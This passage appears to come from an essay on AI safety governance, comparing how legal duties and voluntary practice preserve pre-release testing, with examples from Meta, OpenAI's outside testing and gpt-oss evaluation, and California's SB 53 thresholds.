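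Legal duties seem better at keeping a check in place than at keeping it thorough. Meta kept the privacy review that its FTC order requires but automated most of it. OpenAI kept outside testing, but Apollo, an outside tester, had three days with Astra, far short of the 20 business days in the European code. OpenAI's own tests may have lasted much longer, so Apollo's three days don't prove that OpenAI breached the code.

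Voluntary checks have grown too. To test gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI deliberately retrained it to be as dangerous as possible. No law required OpenAI to have outside experts review this method, but it did so and changed the method after they commented. Critics said OpenAI had left out this kind of test for other models. Fear of a public failure can evidently protect a test from being cut as well as a law can, at least while people remember the last failure.

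These AI safety rules do not protect ordinary software testing. SB 53, for example, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company would not break that law if it stopped checking whether its messaging app still sends photos on old phones, and no system card would mention the change.
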